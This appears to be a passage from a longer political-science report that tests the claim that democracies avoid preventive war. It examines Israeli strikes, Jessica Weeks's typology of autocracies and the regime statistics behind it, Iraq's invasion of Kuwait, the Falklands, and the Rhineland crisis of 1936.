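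Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor. When Bush declined, Olmert ordered Israeli aircraft to bomb it in September 2007. Israel kept quiet about the strike, which let Syria's president pretend that nothing much had happened. Meir Finkel, a retired Israeli brigadier general, notes in *Preventive War: Its Disappearance from Israel's Security Toolbox* (2024) that Olmert went ahead despite the risk of a full-scale war.

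The United States considered a similar attack in 1994, when North Korea was preparing to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb the Yongbyon nuclear complex. American commanders told President Clinton that a war on the peninsula could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, and South Korea's president opposed the strike. While officials were discussing reinforcements in June, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to report that the North would freeze its programme. Levy reasonably includes the episode among cases of preventive thinking, although the attack never took place. Moral objections seem to have played a small part in the decision. The casualty estimates and South Korea's opposition mattered most, and either would probably have stopped a dictator too.

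### Whether limited strikes count

Researchers who agree on nearly all the facts disagree about which cases count as preventive wars. The Israeli scholar Avi Kober, whose categories Finkel uses, calls the 1956 Sinai campaign a preventive war, the 1967 attack preemptive, and Osirak a preventive strike, well short of war. An essay in Quillette (2026) likewise separates Israel's raids on nuclear programmes, including the 2025 raids on Iran, from three major wars that Israel planned carefully, including the one in 1956. Silverstone also calls Osirak a preventive strike, but wrote in 2003 that an American invasion of Iraq would be the first preventive war fought by any democracy, which excludes Sinai as well.

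Whether strikes count as evidence against Schweller should depend on which part of his explanation is being tested. They are poor evidence against his argument that casualties deter democracies, since a raid like Osirak takes an afternoon and risks a dozen pilots. But they are fair evidence against his moral argument, because if citizens of democracies recoil from unprovoked killing based on a forecast, they should recoil from Osirak on a smaller scale, and Israeli voters did not.

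Counting deaths afterwards can also understate the risk a leader accepted. The 2007 strike on Syria is not on any list of wars because Syria chose not to retaliate, but Olmert could not be sure it would hold back when he gave the order. If he saw a one-in-ten chance of a war that would kill 10,000 soldiers, he accepted 1,000 expected deaths, which is the Correlates of War threshold. Researchers studying what democratic leaders are willing to do should use the risk they accepted, though it is hard to estimate. By that measure, the Syria strike was closer to a war than the 1981 Osirak strike, because Iraq was then fighting Iran and shared no border with Israel.

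### Israel as a special case

Schweller treats Israel as an exception, but his evidence concerns its situation rather than its system of government. He notes that military spending averaged 49.8 per cent of Israel's national budget between 1966 and 1975. He also mentions that King David waged two preventive wars, against the Philistines and then Damascus.

One can defend the exception by saying that the rule only ever covered great powers. This is consistent, but it weakens the explanation for the rule. Small democracies also have voters, legislatures and moral scruples, and if these restrain Britain because it is a democracy, they should also restrain Israel.

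The more natural defence is that Israel was uniquely vulnerable. It was a small country with hostile neighbours and, according to an essay on Israeli strategy in the Jewish Virtual Library, it depends on reservists, whose absence from work quickly damages the economy. That is a good reason to strike first once a crisis has begun and the reserves are mobilised, but it explains 1967 better than 1981, when there was no mobilisation to cut short. By 1981 Israel was also at peace with Egypt, its strongest neighbour. Schweller's budget figure has a similar flaw. It covers a decade that began ten years after Sinai and ended six years before Osirak, so it includes none of the disputed cases.

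A constant danger also cannot explain why the same country sometimes decided against preventive war, as the cabinet did in December 1955. Finkel describes later refusals. In December 2016 the defence minister, Avigdor Lieberman, urged Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to launch a surprise attack on Hamas, warning that it planned to seize Israeli communities near Gaza and take hostages. Netanyahu did not agree, and in October 2023 Hamas did roughly what Lieberman had predicted. In 2021 military intelligence was still advising against an attack on the factories where the Lebanese militia Hezbollah was turning rockets into precision weapons. Finkel argues that leaders held back because they had less drastic options short of war, doubted that they could justify the casualties at home, and remembered how badly the 2006 war in Lebanon had gone. He wants Israel to take up preventive war again, so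 he has an interest in stressing these missed chances, but they show a democracy hesitating for much the same reasons that Schweller gives.

The rule that democracies do not start preventive wars can include an exception for gravely threatened democracies only if someone can say in advance which ones qualify. Otherwise the rule cannot be proved wrong, because every government that starts a preventive war feels threatened. South Korea was a democracy by 1994 and lived next to an enemy as dangerous as any of Israel's, yet its president opposed a strike on Yongbyon because Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. Being vulnerable makes waiting more dangerous, but it can also make attacking more dangerous.

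It seems better not to treat Israel as an exception, and to say instead that its leaders sometimes expected to lose so much by waiting that the usual democratic constraints were not enough to stop them. Levy takes this probabilistic position, which implies that a democratic great power might also start a preventive war if it faced a large enough shift in power.

Adding a single case can change the statistics a good deal. The earlier illustration had ten preventive wars, all started by autocracies. If democracies had 25 per cent of the opportunities and were as willing to attack as autocracies, there was only a 6 per cent chance that they would start none of the ten. With one democratic war added, the chance that they would start at most one of the eleven is about 20 per cent. If democracies had 10 per cent of the opportunities, equal willingness would produce almost exactly one democratic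 war in eleven. However, anyone who adds Israel to a list of great powers should also add the preventive wars of small autocracies, and there is no agreed list of those.

### Secret decisions by small cabinets

The Israeli cases fit poorly with the view of Alfred Vagts and George Kennan that preventive action needs secret councils and that a democracy cannot hold them.

| Case | Who decided | When the public found out |
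|---|---|---|
| Sinai, 1956 | Ben-Gurion and a few colleagues, with the full cabinet told a day before | When the attack began |
| Osirak, 1981 | The cabinet, seven months earlier, with a small group choosing the date | The day after the raid |
| Lebanon, 1982 | The cabinet, for a smaller operation than the one that followed | When the invasion began |
| Syria, 2007 | A small security cabinet, with three ministers choosing the moment | Israel confirmed it in 2018 |
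| North Korea, 1994 (no attack) | The president and his advisers, in consultation with South Korea | Newspapers discussed a strike beforehand |

Vagts and Kennan were thinking mostly of the United States. A cabinet with a parliamentary majority can keep a war plan secret without breaking any constitutional rule.

In *When Democracies Choose War*, whose five cases include Lebanon, Katz (2017) argues that elected leaders have to present a war of choice as close to a necessity, because they can't use the state's power on a large scale for long without society's consent. Leaders don't have to make this case for a raid that ends before anyone outside the cabinet hears of it. Voters who would have doubted the forecast beforehand instead judge the result, a ruined reactor and pilots safely home. The leader's k is then the chance of failure multiplied by the penalty for it. With a 10 per cent chance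 of failure and a penalty of 0.5, k is 0.05, low enough for the leader in the worked example to attack.

Only other ministers could still say no, and they sometimes did. The cabinet blocked Ben-Gurion in December 1955 and Sharon in December 1981, but neither refusal lasted a year. Ben-Gurion got rid of Sharett and came back with two allies, while Sharon proposed a smaller plan and then exceeded it.

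## The argument that the kind of autocracy matters more

Israel's ministers could block a war plan because a prime minister who loses the cabinet usually loses office. Some autocrats face a similar constraint. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership voted him out, and his handling of the Cuban missile crisis was among their complaints. Nobody could have removed Joseph Stalin that way. The political scientist Jessica Weeks thinks such differences among autocracies matter more for who starts international conflicts than scholars had assumed when they compared democracies with all other regimes. She set out the theory in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and developed it in a book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014).

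### Who can punish a dictator

Weeks starts with regime insiders, meaning the officials, party leaders or officers whose support a ruler needs. They can punish a ruler for a failed war only if they can act together, which depends on who controls their jobs and safety. If a party committee fills the senior posts and no single person commands the secret police, insiders can share their doubts and vote the ruler out. If the ruler hands out every post and runs the security services, anyone who raises doubts with other insiders risks prison or worse.

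The insiders' attitude to war also matters. Weeks expects civilian insiders to be about as wary of war as voters. They may not fight at the front, but they can lose their positions if the war is lost or the economy is ruined, and she sees no reason to think they gain more from victory than a democratic public does. Officers, by contrast, learn in training to regard force as a normal tool of policy, to distrust diplomacy and to worry about the danger of not acting, and their institution benefits from arms spending.

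Where no insider can punish the leader, the decision depends mostly on the leader's own wishes. Weeks expects people who seize personal control of a state, often through a coup, a revolution or a purge, to be unusually ambitious and comfortable with violence.

Combining the two distinctions gives four types of autocracy, with names that Weeks adapted from the political scientist Dan Slater.

| Type | Who can remove the leader | Expected readiness to use force | Examples in Weeks's book |
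|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian insiders, usually in a ruling party | About the same as a democracy | North Vietnam, the Soviet Union under Khrushchev |
| Junta | Senior officers | Higher than a machine | Argentina in the early 1980s |
| Boss | Nobody, and the leader is a civilian | High | Stalin, Saddam Hussein |
| Strongman | Nobody, and the leader is an officer | High, perhaps slightly above a boss | Egypt under Nasser in 1967 |

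Weeks expects little difference between bosses and strongmen, because a civilian who has fought his way to absolute power probably thinks about force much as an officer does. This report uses "personalist dictatorship" for both. Weeks generally classifies China after 1976 as a machine.

The theory fits into the inequality for preventive war. Weeks says that leaders and insiders weigh the gains from winning compared with staying at peace, the costs of fighting, the additional costs of losing, and the chance of victory. The insiders' power to punish mainly affects k, the leader's political cost. Their civilian or military background affects how they estimate the other terms, since officers who think diplomacy is hopeless will put a low value on peace.

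### How often each type starts a dispute

Weeks tested the theory on militarized interstate disputes from 1946 to 1999. Each observation was an ordered pair of countries in a single year, so Iraq's behaviour towards Kuwait in 1990 was separate from Kuwait's towards Iraq. For each, she recorded whether the first country started a dispute with the second. Working with pairs let her control for the balance of power between the two countries, their alliances and trade, and the distance between them.

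She measured personalism using answers that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had compiled to yes-or-no questions about each regime, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces. The score is the share of answers that indicate personal rule, from 0 to 1. The version that Weeks and Christopher Way used to study nuclear weapons programmes has eight questions, and a regime counts as personalist if its score is above 0.5. Most regimes score near 0 or 1 and very few come close to 0.5, so the exact cutoff makes little difference.

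Bosses and strongmen started significantly more disputes than democracies and machines did. Juntas also started more. Machines and democracies did not differ, which is the most surprising result and has the largest implications. Dan Reiter describes one in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, a set of reviews of the book (Reiter, Downes and colleagues 2016). If constrained autocracies are as peaceful as democracies, he argues, the United States doesn't need to democratise the whole world to make it stable.

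The effects are easiest to see in a later study that disagrees with part of the theory, Kim's *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (2016), which analysed almost 850,000 observations of the same kind with a newer classification of regimes. Kim suspected that hostile neighbours explain both why officers take power and why their governments get into fights, since a country with a disputed border needs a large army and a large army can seize the state. The table converts Kim's estimates into the odds that each type of regime starts a dispute, relative to a democracy. The first column controls for power, alliances, trade and distance. The second also controls for established rivalries and lasting differences between pairs of countries.

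| Regime | Odds relative to a democracy | Odds after allowing for rivalries and lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Bosses stand out in both columns. The military regimes look warlike in the first, but in the second they are statistically indistinguishable from democracies. Kim also found that juntas and strongmen started more disputes than machines only when the dispute concerned territory, as one would expect if territorial conflict rather than military rule explained the difference. These results weaken the part of Weeks's theory that concerns officers and lend some support to the part that concerns restraints on leaders, although that part implies that strongmen should be as dangerous as bosses, and in Kim's figures they are not.

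The evidence that machines start disputes no more often than democracies is also mixed. The 1.2 in the first column is too close to 1 to count as a difference, but the 1.5 in the second column is large enough, and machines start more disputes than democracies in most of Kim's models of this kind. When Kim counted how many disputes each country started in a year, the difference was again too small to distinguish from chance. Machines seem to fall somewhere between democracies and bosses, probably closer to democracies.

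Weeks's four types leave out most autocracies, which adds to the uncertainty. Alex Weisiger, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, counts 627 country-years of machines, 584 of strongmen, 548 of bosses and 294 of juntas, against 1,475 of new or unstable regimes and 1,446 of other stable autocracies, so the four types cover about 41 per cent. The omitted stable regimes include the Gulf monarchies and Iran since 1979. Weisiger thinks some of them could count as machines, because a royal family or a group of clerics can hold the ruler to account. Since Kim finds monarchies the most peaceful type, adding them to the machines would make the machines look more peaceful.

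The other feature is that more than 60 per cent of the machine years belong to communist states. A communist government that believed history was on its side would have a reason, unrelated to accountability, to avoid risky wars. The same belief would make a preventive war seem pointless, so it would matter more here than in a study of ordinary disputes. But Weisiger's preliminary analysis suggests that the peacefulness of machines comes mainly from the non-communist ones, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party and Malaysia under Mahathir Mohamad.

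### What happens to leaders who lose

Weeks's theory predicts that restrained leaders choose their wars more carefully and so win more of them. It also predicts that they are more likely to lose office after a defeat. To test this, she extended the data back to the interwar years. Machines won about as often as democracies, while bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely to lose. Bosses and strongmen were also far more likely to stay in office after a defeat than leaders who faced a domestic audience.

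These results are about as close as anyone has come to measuring k. In the worked example, a leader who could expect to survive half of all defeats was already willing to attack.

The evidence about juntas is thin. They lost three of the eight wars in Weeks's data, a better record than that of personalist regimes. Japan fought four of the eight, and Weeks treats the Pacific War as its only defeat and counts the war in China and two border conflicts with the Soviet Union as draws. Weisiger points out that one could equally say that Japan lost in China and in one of the border conflicts, at Nomonhan. Juntas would then have lost five of eight. If all of Japan's wars are treated as one unsuccessful war, as Weeks does for Germany, juntas lost three of five.

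### Saddam Hussein and Kuwait

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 is Weeks's leading example of a personalist gamble. Iraq owed about $80 billion after its eight-year war with Iran, and Kuwait was pumping more oil than its quota allowed, which lowered the price of the export Iraq depended on. In the usual account, Saddam wanted to cancel Iraq's debts, take Kuwait's oil and gain a better outlet to the Gulf.

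*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), which draws on Iraqi archives, gives Saddam a motive much closer to prevention. As the Soviet Union weakened, he concluded, and said publicly at an Arab summit in Amman in February 1990, that the United States would dominate the world for about five years, until Japan and a united Europe restored a balance. He expected Washington and Israel to use those years to weaken Iraq, the strongest Arab power. From December 1989 Iraqi intelligence was warning of an Israeli surprise attack like the one on Osirak. By the summer of 1990 Saddam had decided that Kuwait's oil policy was part of the same plot, meant to ruin Iraq's economy before the Israelis struck. That autumn he told a visitor, "The battle is broader than Kuwait."

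On this account Saddam attacked because he expected Iraq to be weaker later, but the attack was an unusual preventive war. Kuwait was not the rising state, and seizing it did not reduce American or Israeli strength. Saddam also expected the danger to pass. A state that will recover in five years has much less reason to fight than one that will stay weak, because it loses only what its rivals can take in the meantime. The attack makes sense as prevention only if he doubted that his government would last five years under that pressure.

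If he did doubt it, the remedy was poor, because it gave the United States a reason to send half a million troops. The planning also seems to have been hasty. According to *Emotion, Revolutionary States, and Conflict Initiation*, a conference paper, the Iraqi army lacked even basic maps of Kuwait, which suggests that opportunism alone did not drive the decision. The army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, later said he learned of the invasion only after it had begun.

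Weeks stresses that nobody around Saddam could stop him. A leader answerable to a party committee would have had to explain why the United States would accept the conquest of an oil state next to Saudi Arabia, and might have lost the argument or his job. Hein Goemans, another reviewer, suggests that personal rule can also lead a dictator to misjudge his enemies without knowing it, because the flatterers around him may never tell him anything that contradicts him.

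The archives complicate this account a little. Saddam and his advisers debated the end of the Cold War at length and seem to have shared much of the same suspicion of Israel and the United States. A committee of Baath Party leaders with real power might also have believed in the plot. It might still have rejected the invasion as a response, but the records are weak evidence of how its members would have voted, because nobody in the regime could object safely.

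Goemans argues more generally that to show personalist rule caused a war, a case study has to consider what a machine or a democracy would have done in the same position. Weeks's cases do not do so systematically. Regime type also changes slowly, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden decision for war. Saddam had been president for eleven years before he invaded Kuwait, and Iraqi leaders had claimed some or all of its territory on and off since the 1930s. Personal rule might explain why nothing stopped the invasion in 1990, but not why he wanted to invade then.

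The aftermath is the part of the case that best fits Weeks's theory. A coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991, and rebels took over much of the country the following month. Saddam crushed them and ruled for another twelve years, until a foreign army removed him. Defeat did put him at risk, but from rebels and invaders rather than from colleagues who could vote him out.

### The Argentine junta and the Falklands

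General Leopoldo Galtieri, by contrast, led Argentina with the support of the heads of the navy and air force. He ordered the invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claimed, in April 1982. Argentine forces surrendered on 14 June. His fellow officers removed him within days, and he later went to prison.

The prospect of punishment did not make Galtieri careful. Weeks attributes this to his audience of officers, who thought force was a reasonable way to recover the islands, put too little faith in diplomacy and missed signs that the invasion would be a diplomatic disaster.

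Weisiger doubts that the junta was so foolish. In secret talks British officials had said they would hand over the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and had shown some frustration that the inhabitants would not. To retake the islands, Britain would have to land troops thousands of miles from home with no nearby base. Officers therefore had reasons to expect Britain to give up, although they were wrong. The junta also did not use force in every dispute. In the same period it stayed with a diplomatic process over the Beagle Channel that was going in Chile's favour.

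Goemans's explanation is more awkward for the theory. Galtieri came to power with the support of Admiral Jorge Anaya, the head of the navy, on the understanding that the junta would act on the Falklands. Backing out might have ended his presidency, and Goemans uses a dataset of political leaders to show why this threat was serious. Of 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, roughly 38 per cent did so irregularly, usually through a coup, and about three-quarters of those then faced exile, prison or death. About 60 per cent left in the regular way, and only a tenth of them suffered, all through exile. Overall, about a third of the departing leaders came to harm.

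An audience that can punish a leader for losing a war can also punish him for refusing to start one. In the worked example, a leader whose k is 0.15 keeps the peace because war is worth 1.15 to him and peace 1.2. Suppose the officers would remove him with probability 0.2 if he kept the peace. He values office at 0.5, so the value of peace falls by 0.1 to 1.1, and he attacks even though the audience is no more forgiving of defeat. Weeks's distinction between civilians and officers partly addresses this, and it suggests that the power to punish restrains a leader only if the people who hold it prefer peace.

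The Falklands War was not a preventive war. Britain was planning to withdraw its patrol ship from the area and sell an aircraft carrier, so Argentina's military prospects would probably have improved if it had waited a year or two. The case is useful for studying juntas' domestic politics, but it provides no evidence about how juntas respond to decline.

### Civilian governments that answer to generals

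Historians most often discuss preventive wars involving Germany and Japan, and neither country fits neatly into Weeks's four types. Alexander Downes, the third reviewer, argues that she overlooks civilian governments whose real audience is the army.

Under Japan's constitution of 1889, the army or navy could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister or refusing to name one. In 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, which guarded Japanese interests in Manchuria, started a war there against the prime minister's orders, and the government could not stop them. Weeks classifies Japan as a machine in 1931 and as a junta by 1937, although no coup took place in between and the structure of government did not change. Imperial Germany had elections and a civilian chancellor, but the Kaiser commanded the army and the civilians had no say in its war plans. The plan for war with France required attacking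 through Belgium, which was likely to bring in Britain, the country that German diplomats most wanted to keep out.

Downes expects such governments to be more aggressive than machines, because civilian leaders can lose office for opposing a war and the army can start one without them. He also thinks they may be fairly common. Juntas are the rarest of Weeks's types, but in a dataset of leaders, soldiers were responsible for 52 per cent of the 501 violent or irregular removals whose manner is known.

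Weeks replied that she classifies a constrained regime by who makes up its audience, not by whether the leader is a military officer, so a civilian who answers to generals leads a junta. This fixes the theory but makes it harder to apply, because a researcher has to decide who could actually have removed the leader, often from the same events that the theory is meant to explain. For example, Japan after 1931 looks like a junta partly because its army had started a war.

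Distinguishing among autocracies also changes how to classify the two standard cases of preventive war, Germany in 1914 and Japan in the 1930s. In both regimes, many people had influence, the most powerful of them were military officers, and no one person could do as he liked. Schweller counts both simply as autocracies, while Weeks's theory groups them with Galtieri's Argentina rather than Saddam's Iraq.

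### Unrestrained leaders and violent ones

Weeks gives two reasons why personalist dictators start more conflicts: no one can hold them back, and the kind of person who becomes one is more inclined to use force. The two usually occur together, which makes them hard to separate, but they have different consequences for preventive war.

A lack of restraint lowers k, but a cautious dictator should refuse most preventive wars even when k is zero. A violent or overconfident leader may attack when the odds do not justify it. Suppose the real chance of winning today is 0.5, but the dictator believes it is 0.7. In the worked example, he expects war to be worth 1.3 and peace 1.2, so he attacks, although war is actually worth 0.9. Such a leader would be dangerous even if he faced some risk of removal.

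Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, come closest to separating the effect of institutions from the selection of aggressive leaders. Earlier research had found that revolutions tend to bring such leaders to power. Colgan and Weeks found that revolutions also often end in personalist dictatorship, and that those revolutions are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than revolutions that end in another form of government. If all revolutionary leaders are unusually aggressive, the difference must come from the institutions. The comparison is imperfect, since the revolutionaries who get rid of every rival may be the most aggressive of all.

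A teaching chapter called *Checks and Balances* combines Weeks's classification with an estimate of each leader's personal willingness to use force, and tests in which regimes that willingness makes a dispute more likely. If restraint works as Weeks describes, a leader's willingness should matter a great deal under bosses and strongmen and very little in machines. It mattered in boss regimes, as expected, but also in machines. It made almost no difference in democracies, juntas and strongman regimes.

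The analysis is simple and leaves out the targets of the disputes and most of Weeks's controls, so it should not outweigh her results. Strongmen and junta leaders nearly all scored high on willingness to use force, which may account for the result for strongmen, since a trait that hardly varies within a group cannot explain much of the variation in its members' behavior. The result for machines is harder to dismiss. It suggests that party colleagues may be able to punish a leader afterwards without being able to stop a determined one beforehand.

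Kim cites other evidence that personal background matters. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam studied more than 2,500 leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found that those who had served in the armed forces but never seen combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts. This finding supports Weeks's claim about military training, though combat seems to undo some of the training's effect.

Neither mechanism makes personalist dictators attack everyone. Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry, in *Dictatorial Peace?* (2002), found that no two personalist dictators, and no two military regimes, had gone to war with each other since 1945. There were few such pairs, and many were too far apart and too weak to reach each other. The finding still suggests that the target's regime matters as well as the attacker's, which a study of only the attacker's institutions will miss.

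### From disputes to preventive wars

Nearly all of this evidence concerns militarized interstate disputes, which can include seizing a fishing boat or moving troops to a border. Preventive attacks are a tiny share of these disputes, so how often a regime starts disputes is weak evidence of how often it starts preventive wars.

Suppose that over the same number of years democracies start 100 disputes, two of which are preventive attacks, while bosses start 250. That matches the odds of 2.5 in Kim's first model. The dispute data would be the same whether two or 20 of the bosses' disputes were preventive. If two were, the regimes would be equally willing to attack a rising rival, but if 20 were, bosses would be ten times as willing.

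Personalist rule might also affect preventive war differently from other conflicts. A dictator who expects to rule for another twenty years will personally suffer the consequences of the country's decline, which makes preventive war more likely.

Weak armies make preventive war less likely. Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones, split their forces into rival organisations and prevent units from training together. Downes describes these practices as a standard consequence of insecure rule, and they probably help to explain why personalist regimes lose so many wars. If they lower A's chance of winning today even slightly, the attack stops being worthwhile, as it did when open debate gave the target a warning. A dictator who understands the state of his own army should therefore be more reluctant to attack a strong rival, but one who doesn't, because nobody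 dares to tell him, is more dangerous.

*When personalism matters* (2024) deals more directly with the power shifts that cause preventive wars. It examines states with nuclear latency between 1945 and 2000, meaning those that operated at least a laboratory-scale plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium but had no bomb. These states had about a one in 4,800 chance of starting a dispute with a given country in a given year, compared with about one in 6,700 for other states, a difference of about 40 per cent. Personalist states were more likely than other regimes to seek the technology, with a predicted probability of 9.9 per cent against 5.3 per cent.

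The main finding is that the more personalist the regime, the more nuclear latency increased its tendency to start disputes. The effect was statistically distinguishable from zero only above a personalism score of about 0.66. The proposed explanation is that a dictator who thinks his nuclear potential will deter retaliation becomes bolder, and no insider can tell him that he is wrong.

In the model's terms, though, the latent state is B, the rising state, not the declining state that would start a preventive war. The study therefore gives little direct support to the idea that personalist dictators launch such wars, but it does suggest that they provoke them. A neighbour has more to fear from a nuclear programme if the government running it is likely to become more aggressive as the programme advances, and it has especially little reason to trust a promise of restraint from a ruler whom nobody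 can hold to it.

A few studies test the preventive motive itself. *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) found little evidence that it is a general cause of war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson 2015), however, estimated how power was likely to change and found that larger expected shifts went with a higher risk of war. Expected change is the more suitable measure, because governments that fight preventive wars are reacting to a forecast, and a rival that has already finished rising is usually too strong to attack.

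Schub's *Unfair Fights* (2017) looked at rivals with young nuclear programmes and linked preventive conflict to an imbalance of power between the two sides. Nuclear weapons would do most to change the position of a weak state, which is also the easiest to attack while it lacks them. Schweller's rule leaves out these conflicts with weak opponents.

None of these three studies was designed to compare different kinds of autocracy as attackers. To test Weeks's theory directly, researchers would need to check whether a state expecting a given loss of power is more likely to go to war under a boss than under a machine or an elected government. There have been so few preventive wars that dividing them among five or six regime types would leave one or two in each.

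In Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the regime type that matters is the target's. They collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Attacks were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies were far apart, and if the country building the facilities was highly autocratic. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s. But Israel's elected government destroyed a reactor in Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 1981, when the two countries were not otherwise at war.

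## Why Britain, France and the United States held back

Lists of wars leave out the governments that considered a preventive war and rejected it. Schweller's argument depends heavily on two such decisions. In March 1936 Britain and France let Hitler move troops into the Rhineland, although many people later thought they could still have stopped him with few losses. Between 1945 and 1954 the United States let the Soviet Union build an atomic arsenal, although only the Americans had the bomb for the first four of those years. Both times democracies were losing ground to a dictatorship they distrusted. They may have held back because of their voters and their scruples, or because any government with the same forces and forecasts would have done so.

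### The Rhineland crisis

The peace settlement of 1919 barred Germany from keeping soldiers or fortifications in the Rhineland, the part of Germany next to France and Belgium, and Germany accepted the ban again in the Locarno treaties of 1925. On 7 March 1936 about 30,000 German soldiers marched in. According to Parker's *The First Capitulation*, this let Germany assemble an army for an attack in the west about a hundred miles further forward, and moved its defensive line forward too. Until then France could threaten to invade western Germany if Hitler attacked Poland or Czechoslovakia, France's allies in the east. German fortifications along the border would make that threat much less credible.

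Hitler's breach of both treaties gave France a public justification for fighting, which governments considering preventive war usually lack. A French attack would hardly have been the "unprovoked slaughter" that Brodie thought democracies could not accept. If democratic morality forbids only unprovoked attacks, it should not have stopped France in 1936.

In the conventional account, France could have ended the matter quickly. The online source collection German History in Documents and Images attributes French inaction to an exaggerated idea of German strength and a refusal to act without Britain. French staff officers counted party militias and labour-service units as soldiers, for a total of nearly 300,000. General Maurice Gamelin, the army's chief of staff, had no small force ready for a rapid advance, because the army planned to hold a fortified frontier while reservists assembled. He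 told ministers that serious action would require general mobilisation. That was difficult for Albert Sarraut's caretaker government, which had taken office only in January and faced an election in seven weeks. Mobilising would also have put more pressure on a weak franc.

Some of these obstacles were military but had political origins. After France lost well over a million men in the First World War, its voters and deputies wanted short military service and an army built for defence. By 1936 their earlier choices had made an attack harder and quick success less likely, whatever Sarraut thought about the election. A dictator who inherited the same army would have faced the same mobilisation problem, though he might soon have changed the army.

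Britain offered France little help. Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* quotes the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, who wrote in his memoirs that Hitler should have been called to order, by force if necessary, but that "literally nobody" in Britain was prepared to do it. Even the most warlike wanted to go first to the Council of the League of Nations, which would not have endorsed force. Many people in Britain saw the march into the Rhineland as Germany moving soldiers within its own country.

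Stanley Baldwin's remark about "this pacific democracy" concerned whether voters would have given him a mandate to rearm, and it is weaker evidence about the Rhineland crisis than it looks. He made it in November 1936, in reply to Winston Churchill. *Britain and the Coming of War* prints enough of the speech to show that he was recalling 1932 and 1933, when a disarmament conference was sitting at Geneva and the government's candidate had lost a by-election in Fulham amid strong pacifist feeling. By the time of the crisis, his coalition had won the election of November 1935 on a programme that included some rearmament. Two days after German troops marched in, he asked the House of Commons to approve new defence proposals, as Hansard's *Defence* records.

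The remark suggests that Baldwin thought voters might punish a government merely for preparing to fight, in which case they would presumably punish it more for starting a war. But he was also defending himself against the charge that he had rearmed too late, and blaming the electorate helped his case. The remark is weak evidence of what he would have done in March 1936 if he had believed Britain could win.

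### What British leaders expected from waiting

Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders used appeasement to delay war until Britain could fight on better terms. In their account, these leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected to have to fight eventually, contrary to the familiar view that they misread Hitler and hoped concessions would satisfy him. They thought that the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by the time of the Rhineland crisis, and that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. Levy calls the expectation that Germany's advantage would be temporary the critical factor in the British decision.

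If this is right, Britain had no preventive motive in 1936. Suppose its leaders put their chance of winning at 0.4 if they fought immediately and 0.6 if they waited. In the inequality from the worked example, the loss from waiting, F(p1 − p2), is then −0.2, because Britain gains by waiting. The terms on the other side total at least 0.8 even if k, the leader's political cost, is zero, so a British dictator with no voters to fear should also have waited.

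Hitler, by contrast, had a reason to hurry. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943 to 1945, because after that its lead would shrink as other countries rearmed.

Ripsman and Levy's explanation relies on what British leaders believed, but dread of war may have made those leaders more willing to accept high estimates of German strength. British officials did overrate the German bomber force. Historians also disagree about how strong Germany was relative to Britain and France. Schweller cites Williamson Murray, who concluded that the Allies could have beaten Germany as late as 1938. He also cites Stephen Schuker, who argued in 1986 that by the time of the Rhineland crisis Germany was already far stronger than Britain and France combined, and that the last chances to check it had come in the first half of the 1930s.

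If Schuker is right, Schweller's argument loses the best-known example of democratic restraint, because a democracy that declines to attack a stronger rival has passed up no real opportunity for preventive war. The absence of democratic preventive wars is also less surprising if democracies had fewer opportunities to start them.

But Schuker's view also moves the question back to 1933, when the German army was still near the treaty limit of 100,000 men and France could probably have won. The events of that year fit Schweller's argument better. Józef Piłsudski, who ruled Poland without much regard for its parliament, is said to have sounded out Paris about joint action against Hitler. Historians dispute whether he was serious, and in January 1934 Poland signed a non-aggression pact with Germany instead. France did nothing. It had used force against a weak Germany in 1923, when French and Belgian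 troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect unpaid reparations. German workers stopped work, Britain disapproved, the franc fell, and in 1924 French voters voted out the governing majority. French politicians had good reason to expect a high k if they used force again.

### Doubts about what a victory would achieve

Silverstone, as summarised by Levy, explains 1936 differently. British leaders feared that even successful force would not solve their security problem, because it would leave an unstable settlement that Germans and others regarded as illegitimate. British and French leaders also worried that their countries would not stay united behind a war they had started, and only this second worry depends on democratic politics.

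*Preventive War and the Political Costs of War Initiation* (2008) argues that Nazi leaders could have presented an Allied attack as unprovoked aggression, and that Germans would have responded with nationalist anger and support for a war of revenge. It concludes that a preventive war in the mid-1930s would not have spared the Allies the terrible losses of the later war.

*La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936* treats as legends two beliefs behind the hope that a sharp defeat would have finished Hitler, namely that his generals opposed the march and that his troops had orders to retreat if the French resisted. The generals had wanted to reoccupy the zone since the end of 1933, and the army never received such an order. This makes it less likely that a defeat would have brought Hitler down quickly, but it does not establish Silverstone's conclusion. A Germany beaten in 1936 might have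 wanted revenge, but it would also have had fewer means to take it, and nobody can observe how large the second war would have been. Levy thinks the argument about what leaders feared is important but needs further evidence.

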